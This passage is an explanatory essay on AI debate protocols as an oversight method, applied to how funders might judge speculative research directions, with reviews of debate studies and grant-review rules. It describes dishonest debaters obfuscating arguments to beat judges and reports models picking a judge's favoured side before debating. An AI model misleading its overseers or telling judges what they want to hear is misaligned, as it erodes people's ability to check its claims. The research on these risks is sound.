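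Barnes and Christiano add that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check. After twenty years of mathematics, the leader of the theory team might have good reason to think a definition is promising, but that experience would count for little in a step-by-step debate.

### Putting the burden on the advocate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The advocate splits a claim into parts, and the critic gives each part a probability. The advocate must then point to a probability that is too high or too low. If neither debater can find a flaw, the critic wins.

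This stops the dishonest debater but can also make honest ones lose. A critic can defeat a correct argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts, so an advocate can count on winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in those probabilities. If every workable way of splitting a true claim into parts is unstable, the advocate loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge can't tell an unstable but correct argument from a false one. In July 2026 they corrected a mistake in their definition of stability, but advocates still need a stable argument.

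Advocates can make stable arguments when they have enough independent evidence. This favors the benchmark team, which can produce a new result every month. It is unclear how often honest arguments in real disputes are stable. Barnes praised the mathematics but said it shouldn't change people's views much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

### Which claims are fragile

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, and a way to calculate how fragile a claim is. It works as follows:

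1. Alice answers the question, splits her claim into parts and says which parts are true. The debaters have already agreed on a rule for getting from the parts to the whole, such as "the claim is true if most of its parts are".
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in the parts. If the score is above a set limit, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one part at random, with odds that he works out from the rule, and they debate that part in the same way.
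4. After a set number of levels, a person judges the part they have reached. Alice wins if she was right about it.

If Alice's claim is false, she must be wrong about at least one part, but Bob may not know which. The sensitivity score is 1 divided by the highest chance Bob can guarantee himself of picking a wrong part.

For example, suppose Alice claims that most published papers support a statistical assumption, and she counts two-thirds of them as support. If most papers don't support it, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counted. Bob can check one of the papers she counted at random and will find a mistake at least one time in four, so the score is 4. If she had counted 50 papers out of 99, a single mistake could make her claim false, and the score would be 50.

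Each further level multiplies the difficulty. With a score of 4 at each of three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in one debate, so he might need about 190 debates to be 95% sure of catching it. With a score of 10 at each level, the chance could be as low as 1 in 1,000, and he might need about 3,000 debates.

| Alice's claim | Score | Score over three levels |
|---|---|---|
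| Most of the evidence supports this (and two-thirds of it does) | 4 | 64 |
| All ten steps of this plan will work | 10 | 1,000 |
| At least one of these ten routes will work | 1 | 1 |
| None of these ten routes will work | 10 | 1,000 |

The first two scores come from Li and colleagues, who show that a claim scores n if all n of its parts must be true. A plan fails if any one of its ten steps fails, and Bob may have to guess which. Li and colleagues don't discuss research plans, and the last two scores are inferences from their definition. If none of the ten routes works, Alice is wrong whichever one she says will work, so Bob doesn't have to guess. If she says that no route works, she is wrong if even one does, and Bob has to guess which.

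If these inferences are right, the protocol penalizes fragile claims rather than speculative ones. With a limit of 4, Alice would lose if she claimed that a ten-step plan would work, even before Bob disputed any step. She would also lose if she claimed that ten routes were all hopeless. The burden therefore depends on how the question is framed and which debater has to defend the claim.

Direction B, the five-step plan with a 5% chance of success, shows how much framing could matter. The claim that all five steps will work scores 5 and is probably false. But B's advocate only has to show that its chance is above 2.25%, which would make it a better bet than direction A. Suppose each step has either a 55% or a 40% chance of working, and the advocate says that all five have 55%. B's chance falls below 2.25% only if he is wrong about at least three steps. Bob would then have at least a three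 in five chance of picking one of those steps, so the claim that B is the better bet scores only about 1.7.

A low score is little help if the judge can't settle the last part she is asked to decide, and nobody can look up whether a step in an untried plan has a 55% or a 40% chance of working. Li and colleagues' guarantee for honest advocates also assumes that Alice can answer every part correctly. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance of working, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will, but Alice doesn't know which one to name.

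Better rules alone probably won't make fragile claims easy to check. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can check a given breakdown of a claim with much less effort than theirs if it asks people for verdicts without using any knowledge of how they reach them. The advocate would instead have to find a less fragile argument.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has sketched how a company might use debate to supervise an AI system that helps developers choose research directions. The sketch excludes value judgments, which funders usually have to make when they compare the upsides of two directions. It also assumes tasks on which a person could get meaningful results in 5 to 15 days, not counting computing time, so the theory team's five-year project would be far outside its scope.

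UK AISI acknowledges that some truths may be knowable only from experience with many examples, and that unstable questions would get no answer. Giving no answer is safer than giving a wrong one, but it can still bias funding if a foundation has to spend its money anyway. If the debate endorses a benchmark project and gives no answer on a theory project, the foundation will probably fund the benchmark project.

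### Co-Scientist's tournament

Google's hypothesis-ranking system, Co-Scientist, is a practical example of debate between research ideas. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents, some of which propose hypotheses while others review them. A ranking agent runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs by simulating a scientific debate. Each result changes the hypotheses' Elo ratings, which work like chess ratings. Another agent refines the top-rated hypotheses and enters the new versions in the tournament.

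The system's default criteria include novelty, plausibility, and testability within limits that the scientist using it sets. The scientist can also add other criteria and preferences. Under the defaults, the theory team's proposal could do badly even in a fair debate, because it offers nothing to test yet.

Gottweis and colleagues tested whether simulating a debate improves the ranking. They gave the ranking agent pairs of ideas in which one was known to be correct, and told it either to compare them directly or to simulate a debate. In 2,000 matches between ideas of any rating, debate did no better than direct comparison when the agent used an older Gemini model, but did better when it used a newer one. In 1,800 matches between highly rated ideas, debate did better with both models. Debate also nearly eliminated the older model's tendency to favor whichever idea came second.

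This is encouraging evidence that debate can separate two ideas that both look good. But choosing a good bet is different from finding a correct answer, and the test didn't include ideas that would probably fail but would be very valuable if they succeeded. It therefore can't show whether debate would judge such ideas fairly.

The system's ideas can clearly be useful, but its laboratory successes have the same limitation. They came from ideas that someone could check quickly or had already checked. Experts picked five existing drugs from its 30 top-ranked suggestions for treating a form of leukemia, and three of the drugs reduced the survival of leukemia cells. When Gottweis and colleagues later tested combinations of drugs, they exposed the cells for three or four days. In another case, the system took two days to explain how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria, and its explanation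 matched a discovery that researchers had made but not yet published.

### What debate does to judges

Debate seems to help people with contested questions that have known answers. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged factual claims before and after hearing either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer about half the time. Debate raised the share of correct judgments from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, the share fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

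When a lone adviser argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge ended with the right answer only 49% of the time. An executive who hears only from the head of the benchmark team could be similarly misled.

Rahman and colleagues selected claims that reliable sources could verify and avoided those whose truth depended heavily on the date. These choices were sensible for measuring accuracy, but they excluded predictions about research that nobody has done.

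A larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), found that the benefit may not extend to AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of debates about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a clear improvement but not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing a single adviser didn't help.

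Results for model judges varied widely when the researchers hadn't given them any beliefs beforehand:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the drop for Gemma, a small open model, almost certainly isn't. A foundation that replaced its human judge with a cheap model could therefore make worse decisions with debate than without it.

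Carro and colleagues also let groups of model judges discuss their verdicts. In three-judge panels of copies of the same model, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. In seven-judge panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8%. A lone supporter of the theory team might therefore do badly on a panel of identical models, whether or not its verdict was right.

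Earlier experiments reviewed by Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but without such an advantage it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This is a problem for long shots like the theory team's project, whose advocate knows more mathematics than the judge but may know little more about whether the project will succeed.

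Choosing a research direction is more like debating a question that has no answer key. An earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), used 145 moral dilemmas and other disputed questions. Before some debates, the researchers told a model about a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own view, then let it choose a side. The models tended to choose the judge's side. This resembles the worry that advocates will learn to propose whatever the judge already favors, although these models had not been trained to win debates.

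Somewhat reassuringly, the same study found that models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But the second speaker had a significant advantage when debaters took turns, so the order in which two teams present could affect which one gets funded. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) also found that rhetoric can sway human judges regardless of which side is right.

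### How to test for the bias directly

None of these experiments compared short-horizon research directions with long-horizon ones. Their results could fit a bias toward measurable work, a bias toward bold claims, or no bias.

An experimenter could test this directly by inventing projects with known odds of success, as in the test that separates the effects of incentives from those of argument. Real projects would be a poor choice, partly because a model judge may have read how the research turned out. Both debaters would get evidence from which a careful reader could estimate the odds, but the judge would see only the debate.

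To isolate the effect of time horizon on judges, an experimenter could write two versions of each project that differ only in whether results arrive after six months or five years. The experimenter would vary novelty and the availability of early proxies separately, since judges might react to those instead. The experimenter would also have to tell judges that a late payoff is worth as much as an early one, because otherwise they could reasonably prefer the faster project.

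The slower project should be better in half of the pairs and worse in the other half. Suppose judges wrongly choose the faster project in 40% of the pairs where the slower one is better, and wrongly choose the slower project in 15% of the rest. That 25-point gap would be evidence of a bias toward speed. If both error rates were 30%, the judges would be equally likely to wrongly favor either project.

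Other judges would read the files without hearing a debate. If they showed the same gap, debate wouldn't be the cause. The experimenter would need about 385 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in how often judges choose the slower project. She should test people and several models separately because they responded so differently in Carro and colleagues' study.

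She could also test the inference about framing by asking some advocates to defend "this plan will work" and others to defend "this plan's chance of success is high enough to justify its cost". If the inference is right, long plans should do better under the second wording, even though the evidence is the same.

A further experiment could train debaters on the judges' verdicts and let them choose which project to propose. Rahman's and Carro's debaters weren't trained this way, so those studies can't show what debaters learn when they are rewarded only for winning. If the trained debaters increasingly proposed fast projects worth no more than the slow ones, that would support the fear that debate teaches advocates to avoid long-term work.

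Even this design would probably understate any bias against speculative research. Its invented long shots come with files that let a careful reader estimate the odds, so they are much easier to assess than real ones.

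## Debate rules that give speculative and neglected options a fair hearing

A funder can change how it runs debates before it knows exactly how large the bias is. Six rules might help speculative or neglected directions, each by changing a different part of the procedure. Nobody seems to have tested any of them fully in debates about research directions. Evidence is limited even for ordinary grant review. Boudreau notes in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that researchers have done little to establish cause and effect in peer review.

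| Rule | What it changes | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|
| State chance and upside separately, with ranges | The advocates' claims | A small pilot in grant review; NIH uses part of the idea |
| Make critics give a probability | The critics' replies | Theory for AI debate |
| Add a debater who proposes an omitted option | Who takes part | Experiments on group decisions, using related methods |
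| Score how neglected a direction is | How the judge values it | A published formula, which the pilot left out |
| Give credit for dividing the judges | How several judges' scores combine | An experiment with invented scores |
| Reserve part of the budget | What the verdict decides | Small public programs |

### Stating the chance and the upside separately

Grant reviewers often give a project's impact a single score. Franzoni and Veugelers explain that this hides the difference between a likely small gain and an unlikely large one. A reviewer who thinks a project could transform its field, but probably won't, gives it a low score, and the panel can't tell that score from one given to a project that will probably work but achieve little.

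Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, proposed asking about value and probability separately. Wu (2024), in *Predicting Progress*, describes how the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, tried this in 2023 with the forecasting site Metaculus:

1. Staff and applicants agreed on two milestones for each of five life-science projects, one fairly safe and one more ambitious.
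2. Experts estimated the chance that the project would reach each milestone if it received $50 million over five years.
3. They rated the scientific and social impact of reaching it, giving a middle estimate and a range.
4. Impact scores ran from 1 to 10, and each point meant twice as much impact as the point below.

The pilot produced 19 reviews. In one project, the experts gave the safe milestone an 88% chance of success on average and the ambitious one 36%. But they rated the ambitious one 1.8 points higher for scientific impact, which makes it about 3.5 times as valuable if achieved. If we take those averages at face value, the ambitious milestone had about 40% more expected value.

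Most reviewers liked the method. One said that in ordinary reviews, people who doubt that a project will work tend to mark down its impact too. But the pilot had no control group, so it can't show that separate questions lead to different choices. The Harvard experiment suggests they may not, since its reviewers scored feasibility separately and still expected less impact from novel proposals.

NIH has adopted part of the idea for most research grant applications due on or after January 25, 2025, according to its *Progress on Implementation of the Simplified Review Framework* (2025). Reviewers now give one score for a project's importance and another for its rigor and feasibility, but they still give an overall score and can weigh the parts as they like. Franzoni and Veugelers cite evidence that reviewers give a proposal's methods about twice as much weight as its potential impact. A registered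 field experiment, *Bias in Grant Peer Review* (2025), should provide better evidence. It uses a new form on which reviewers list a project's possible outcomes, then judge how useful and likely each one is.

In a debate, the advocates would state these figures themselves, which would give them new ways to cheat, for example by choosing vague milestones. One of Wu's reviewers complained that the method rewards milestones that a team can claim to have reached by some "good enough" standard. "Publish a definition of machine belief" would be such a milestone for the theory team, while "Predict which of ten unfamiliar models will lie" would be much harder to fudge. Wu recommends that the funder's staff or the reviewers set the milestones, with or without the applicants' help.

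An advocate could also abuse ranges by exaggerating how uncertain an upside is. On the pilot's scale, an upside that is equally likely to score 7 or 9 is worth 25% more on average than a certain 8, because a 9 counts for so much more than an 8. Experts with nothing to gain have less reason to exaggerate. The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal* describes more than 100 evaluations of research by paid experts, with uncertainty intervals, though these experts were judging papers rather than the potential of proposed research.

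Proposers can also split their estimate of the chance of success. Wu and Dworkin (2023), in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, separate the chance that an outcome is possible from the chance that the proposed method will achieve it. The theory team might say there is a 25% chance that a workable definition of machine belief exists and a 20% chance that the team can find one if so, which gives a 5% chance overall. A critic would then have to say which figure is wrong. But Franzoni and Stephan distinguish high risk from radical uncertainty, and the theory team's problem may be of the second kind, in which case nobody has a sound basis for either figure and splitting the estimate doesn't help.

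### Asking critics for a number

A similar rule should require critics to estimate a direction's chance of success, because a judge can't tell from a list of flaws how much they matter. In *Peer review*, a study of mock evaluations, the risks of a proposal predicted reviewers' scores better than its strengths did. Without the rule, a critic of direction B can name five doubtful steps and stop there. If he also had to estimate B's chance of success and said 3%, B would win even if all five flaws were real, because it needs only a 2.25% chance to beat direction A.

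The Good Science Project has suggested that science agencies try asking reviewers for percentages. In work on AI debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues went further and made giving probabilities the critic's only job. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes an earlier protocol in which the advocate instead gives a probability for each step of a calculation. The critic either accepts each probability or stops the debate to dispute it, and the judge then has to settle only the disputed figure. If the critic never objects, the advocate wins.

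Both protocols assume that someone can eventually settle a disputed probability, but nobody can do that for an untried research plan. A critic could exploit this, especially against plans that need every step to work, because small cuts to each step's chance multiply. For example, each of B's five steps has a 55% chance of working. A critic who says 46% for each sounds reasonable, but that lowers B's overall chance from about 5% to about 2.1%, which is enough to make B lose.

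The funder could score critics' forecasts and trust the critics with good records. Suppose the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If a critic says 5% when the true chance is 50%, his average penalty is about 0.2 higher than if he had given the true chance. If he says 0.5% when the true chance is 5%, it is only about 0.002 higher. Both forecasts are ten times too low, but the second error adds 100 times less to his penalty.

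A critic could therefore call every long shot hopeless and keep an excellent forecasting record for years. The error would probably become clear after 100 projects like B, because about five would have succeeded, while the critic's forecasts would imply a success rate of about one in 200. An AI critic could debate that many projects in a day, but the projects would still take years.

### A seat for an option nobody has proposed

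Better forecasts don't help a direction that no one argues for, and two trained debaters might both propose the benchmark project. A funder could add a third debater who must propose something the other two left out and wins only if the judge picks it.

Management researchers have studied two related methods since the 1970s. A devil's advocate attacks the proposed plan, and dialectical inquiry also requires someone to present a rival plan. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in past research, groups using either method performed better than groups relying on expert advice without any conflict.

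The third debater would be doing something closer to dialectical inquiry, and it isn't clear that any benefit comes from the rival plan. Cosier thought the evidence for dialectical inquiry was inconclusive. He noted findings that devil's advocacy may work better, and suggested that people might get the same benefits without specifying an alternative.

Formal opposition can also backfire. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (1994) compared groups whose members scored high or low on cognitive complexity, roughly the ability to see an issue from several sides. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry but took longer to make plans. Devil's advocate groups whose members scored low also made worse recommendations than the other groups and had less equal participation. *The impact of strategic dissent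 on organizational outcomes* (2018) notes that four decades of research had not produced consistent findings about real disagreement among managers.

Still, these studies mostly tested whether criticism improves a decision, while the third seat is meant to widen the range of options. If a devil's advocate criticized the benchmark team, the foundation might end up with a better benchmark project but still no theory project.

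A rough calculation suggests that adding a speculative option brings a small gain. Suppose each option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 2 units. A judge who can measure two options and picks the better one gets 1.33 units on average. Adding a third option raises this to 1.50 if she can measure it too, or to 1.42 if she knows only that it is worth 1 on average, as with a speculative direction.

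The new debater also leaves fewer turns for the others. In a six-turn debate, two debaters get three turns each, while three debaters get two each. B's advocate needed three turns to win in the earlier example, so a third seat could hurt B if someone had already proposed B, unless the funder made the debate longer.

An ally of the benchmark team could misuse the seat by proposing a decoy, such as a slightly worse benchmark project. Paying the debater only for winning should discourage this, as long as nobody else is paying him.

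### Scoring how neglected a direction is

A judge normally asks what a direction is worth. Wu and Dworkin suggest that a funder may care more about what its own money changes:

impact of funding = expected value with funding − expected value without it.

What would happen without the foundation's funding can matter more than anything said in the debate. Suppose another laboratory has a 60% chance of producing direction A's result if the foundation doesn't fund it. Funding A then adds only 0.3 units, not 0.9. If nobody else would fund B, a judge who gives it a 1% chance of success still values it at 0.4 units and should choose it.

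The Federation's pilot didn't test this. Its five projects were the kind that universities and companies seldom take on, so the organizers assumed nothing would happen without funding.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers currently penalize neglected directions. Azoulay and Greenblatt studied more than 100,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2015, using four signs of risk-taking, including standing out from others in one's field. Marginal Revolution's *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025) quotes their finding that NIH renewed risky grants less often on all four measures. Franzoni and Veugelers put the reduction at 4% to 9.5%. This suggests that unusual work is at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that funding more of it would produce better science.

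Researchers may have neglected a direction because it is hopeless. The formula accounts for this, since a hopeless direction is worth little with or without funding, but a simple bonus for working alone would reward it anyway. Both the formula and the bonus would tempt applicants to define their work so narrowly that nobody else could be doing it. For example, the benchmark team might present itself as the only group reducing false answers about Portuguese tax law. The judge should therefore ask who else is working on the underlying problem, even if they use different methods.

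Forecasts that a direction will stay neglected are also hard to check. When the foundation funds a project, it never learns whether someone else would have produced the result. But it could count how many of the results promised in proposals it turned down were produced by others. If many were, its judges have been exaggerating how much its money matters.

### Credit for proposals that divide the judges

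When several judges score a proposal, most funders average their scores. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) tested whether scientists would prefer to give proposals some credit for disagreement among judges. They recruited 313 biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants and asked each one to rank four proposals at a time, using real titles and abstracts but invented scores from 30 reviewers. They varied the scores at random to separate the effect of the average from the effect of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

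The scientists mainly wanted high average scores, but they accepted an average 0.1 points lower, on a nine-point scale, in return for one more unit of variance. This preference for variance was stronger among scientists whose own work was closer to the proposal. They didn't especially like proposals whose scores formed two opposing camps. They also gave very high and very low scores about equal weight, which counts against the argument that golden tickets are needed because negative reviews have too much power.

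Carson and colleagues then applied these preferences to four sets of scores, including those from the competitions at a US medical school where reviewers saw one another's invented scores. About 10% of the funding decisions at the margin changed when they used the preferences of the scientists closest to each proposal's field, compared with about 5% when they used those of the whole group.

A bonus of 0.1 points per unit of variance would have helped the theory team in an earlier example. Two reviewers each gave the benchmark team a 5, while one gave the theory team a 3 and the other gave it a 7. The theory team's scores have a variance of 4, so the team would win by 5.4 to 5.0 with the bonus. If the reviewers then saw each other's scores and moved closer together, as they did in the experiment, the theory team's average would fall to about 4.85 and its variance to about 1.9, and it would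 win by only 0.04 points.

The variance bonus gives an enthusiastic friend more influence. If two reviewers give a proposal a 5 and a friend raises his score from 5 to 9, the average rises by 1.33 points and the bonus adds another 0.36. The bonus also means that once a reviewer's score is more than five points below the average, lowering it further raises the proposal's total. Carson and colleagues mention reports that some NIH reviewers have inflated the scores of proposals they liked and cut those of competitors, which NIH has since tried to discourage. Using variance only to break ties would be a fairly safe compromise, and Carson and colleagues say it roughly matches what the scientists wanted.

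A more basic problem is that the study measured scientists' preferences, not how the research turned out. In Wang's test with rejected machine-learning papers, the ones that most divided reviewers did only slightly better than papers picked at random, and the difference could have been chance. The novel proposals at Harvard didn't divide reviewers more than the others did, so giving credit for disagreement might not have helped them.

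The preference for disagreement also weakens when money is short. Carson and colleagues asked another 250 scientists to choose four of ten projects and then drop one. They tended to drop a project with more disagreement than those they kept. When they could add a fifth project instead, they showed no preference for disagreement. A funder that relies on its judges' preference for controversial work might find that this preference disappears in the first round of budget cuts.

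### A reserved share of the budget

A funder can protect speculative projects from such cuts by reserving money for them, so that the debate decides only which of them to fund.

If the foundation fills all ten of its slots with projects like A, it can expect 9.0 units. With eight projects like A and two like B, it can expect 7.2 + 4.0 = 11.2. But if B's true chance of success is only 0.5%, each B is worth 0.2, and the mix yields 7.6. The mix is better than funding only projects like A whenever B's chance of success is above 2.25%.

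| B's true chance | Ten of A | Eight of A, two of B | Ten of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.0 | 11.2 | 20.0 |
| 2.25% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.5% | 9.0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |

The last column shows that a reserve is never the best choice for a funder that knows B's chance of success and cares only about the average. Such a funder would put either everything or nothing into B. The case for a reserve is that the foundation doesn't know the chance and needs to avoid a bad mistake. With a reserve, it still gets 7.2 units if B turns out to be worthless.

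A reserve will usually look like a waste, though. Even if B's chance really is 5%, there is about a 90% chance that both long shots fail, and then the foundation gets less than it would have from ten projects like A. An executive who has to defend each year's results would probably cancel the reserve before a long shot succeeded.

Existing reserves are much smaller than two slots in ten. Franzoni and Veugelers report that NIH has created four programs for high-risk research, one of which is now on hold. Together they account for about 0.15% of the money NIH gives to outside researchers. NSF's new X-Labs program, which supports independent teams, receives about 2% of the agency's research budget, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*. However, X-Labs projects don't have to be high-risk.

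Setting aside money for risky projects may not be enough to get them funded. From 1990 to 2006, NSF let program directors fund such projects without outside review, but Franzoni and Veugelers say the directors routinely used only a small part of the available funds. A funder could require directors to spend all the money, but they would then have to fund weak proposals in years with no good ones. Letting them carry unspent money forward would be more sensible, though a cautious director might never spend it.

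Applicants would also have a reason to present safe work as risky. To qualify for the reserve, the benchmark team could claim that its project had only a 10% chance of working and an enormous upside, then report a modest improvement as a success. Reserved slots can also be less varied than they look. Two theory teams that rely on the same definition of belief will both fail if it is wrong. Franzoni and Veugelers add that it can be hard to tell how closely research paths are linked, and that balancing a portfolio may mean rejecting a good proposal, which seems unfair to the people who wrote it.

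### Inflated promises and Pascal's mugging

Most of these rules give more credit for upside, which invites advocates to promise too much. The thought experiment called Pascal's mugging is an extreme version of this problem. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an astronomical reward. You think he is almost certainly lying. If you judge the offer by multiplying the reward by the tiny chance that he is honest, he can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

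A research advocate could do the same. Suppose direction C has no real prospects, but its advocate claims a 0.1% chance of 4,000 units. That is worth 4.0 on average, twice as much as B. If the judge cuts the chance to 0.01%, the advocate can raise the claimed upside to 40,000 and keep the average at 4.0. Forecasting records won't prevent this, because the penalty for exaggerating a tiny chance is very small.

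One reply is that the judge should believe larger promises less. Suppose she gives a promise of u units a 2/u chance of coming true. B's 40 units then have a 5% chance and C's 4,000 have a 0.05% chance, so both have an expected value of 2.0 units and C's advocate gains nothing by exaggerating. If the chance she assigns falls faster, say as 80/u², B is still worth 2.0 but C is worth only 0.02. But she would then also dismiss a real discovery worth 4,000 units. In 1990, for example, an accurate estimate of the value of mRNA vaccines would have sounded too large to believe.

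Judges need to discount honest advocates' estimates too. Suppose ten directions are all worth 40 units if they succeed, and each advocate is equally likely to estimate 20 or 80. A judge who picks the highest estimate will almost always pick an 80, which is twice the true value. The more proposals she compares, the more she should expect the highest estimate to be too high.

She could instead limit how much upside anyone may claim, as the Federation's ten-point scale does. Reviewers learned that an average NIH grant scores about 5 for scientific impact and that a 10 means 32 times as much impact. If A scored 5, B's upside of 40 times as much would be slightly above the top of the scale. With its upside capped at 32, B would still be worth 1.6 on average, more than A, and nobody could claim a larger upside for C than for B.

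But a cap reduces the reward for aiming higher. Franzoni and Veugelers mention Stephan's comparison with figure skating, where women attempt fewer quadruple jumps in competition, arguably because the extra points don't make up for the risk of failing.

The reserve limits the damage even if the judge can't tell which promises are false. If C's advocate fooled her completely, C could take two slots and the foundation would lose 1.8 units, compared with ten slots and 9.0 units without a reserve. But the reserve doesn't protect honest long shots from C, because they compete for the same two slots. Drawing lots among the plausible ones would at least prevent a bigger promise from improving an option's chances.

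The foundation could also pay in stages, so that it would lose one year's funding instead of five if a team's promise proved empty. Franzoni and Veugelers think staged funding suits projects that can start small and have clear interim milestones. They consider such projects unusual in the natural sciences because so much of the work needs costly equipment. The theory team needs little equipment, but it would still have to name a specific result to prove in the first year, one that it could fail to prove.
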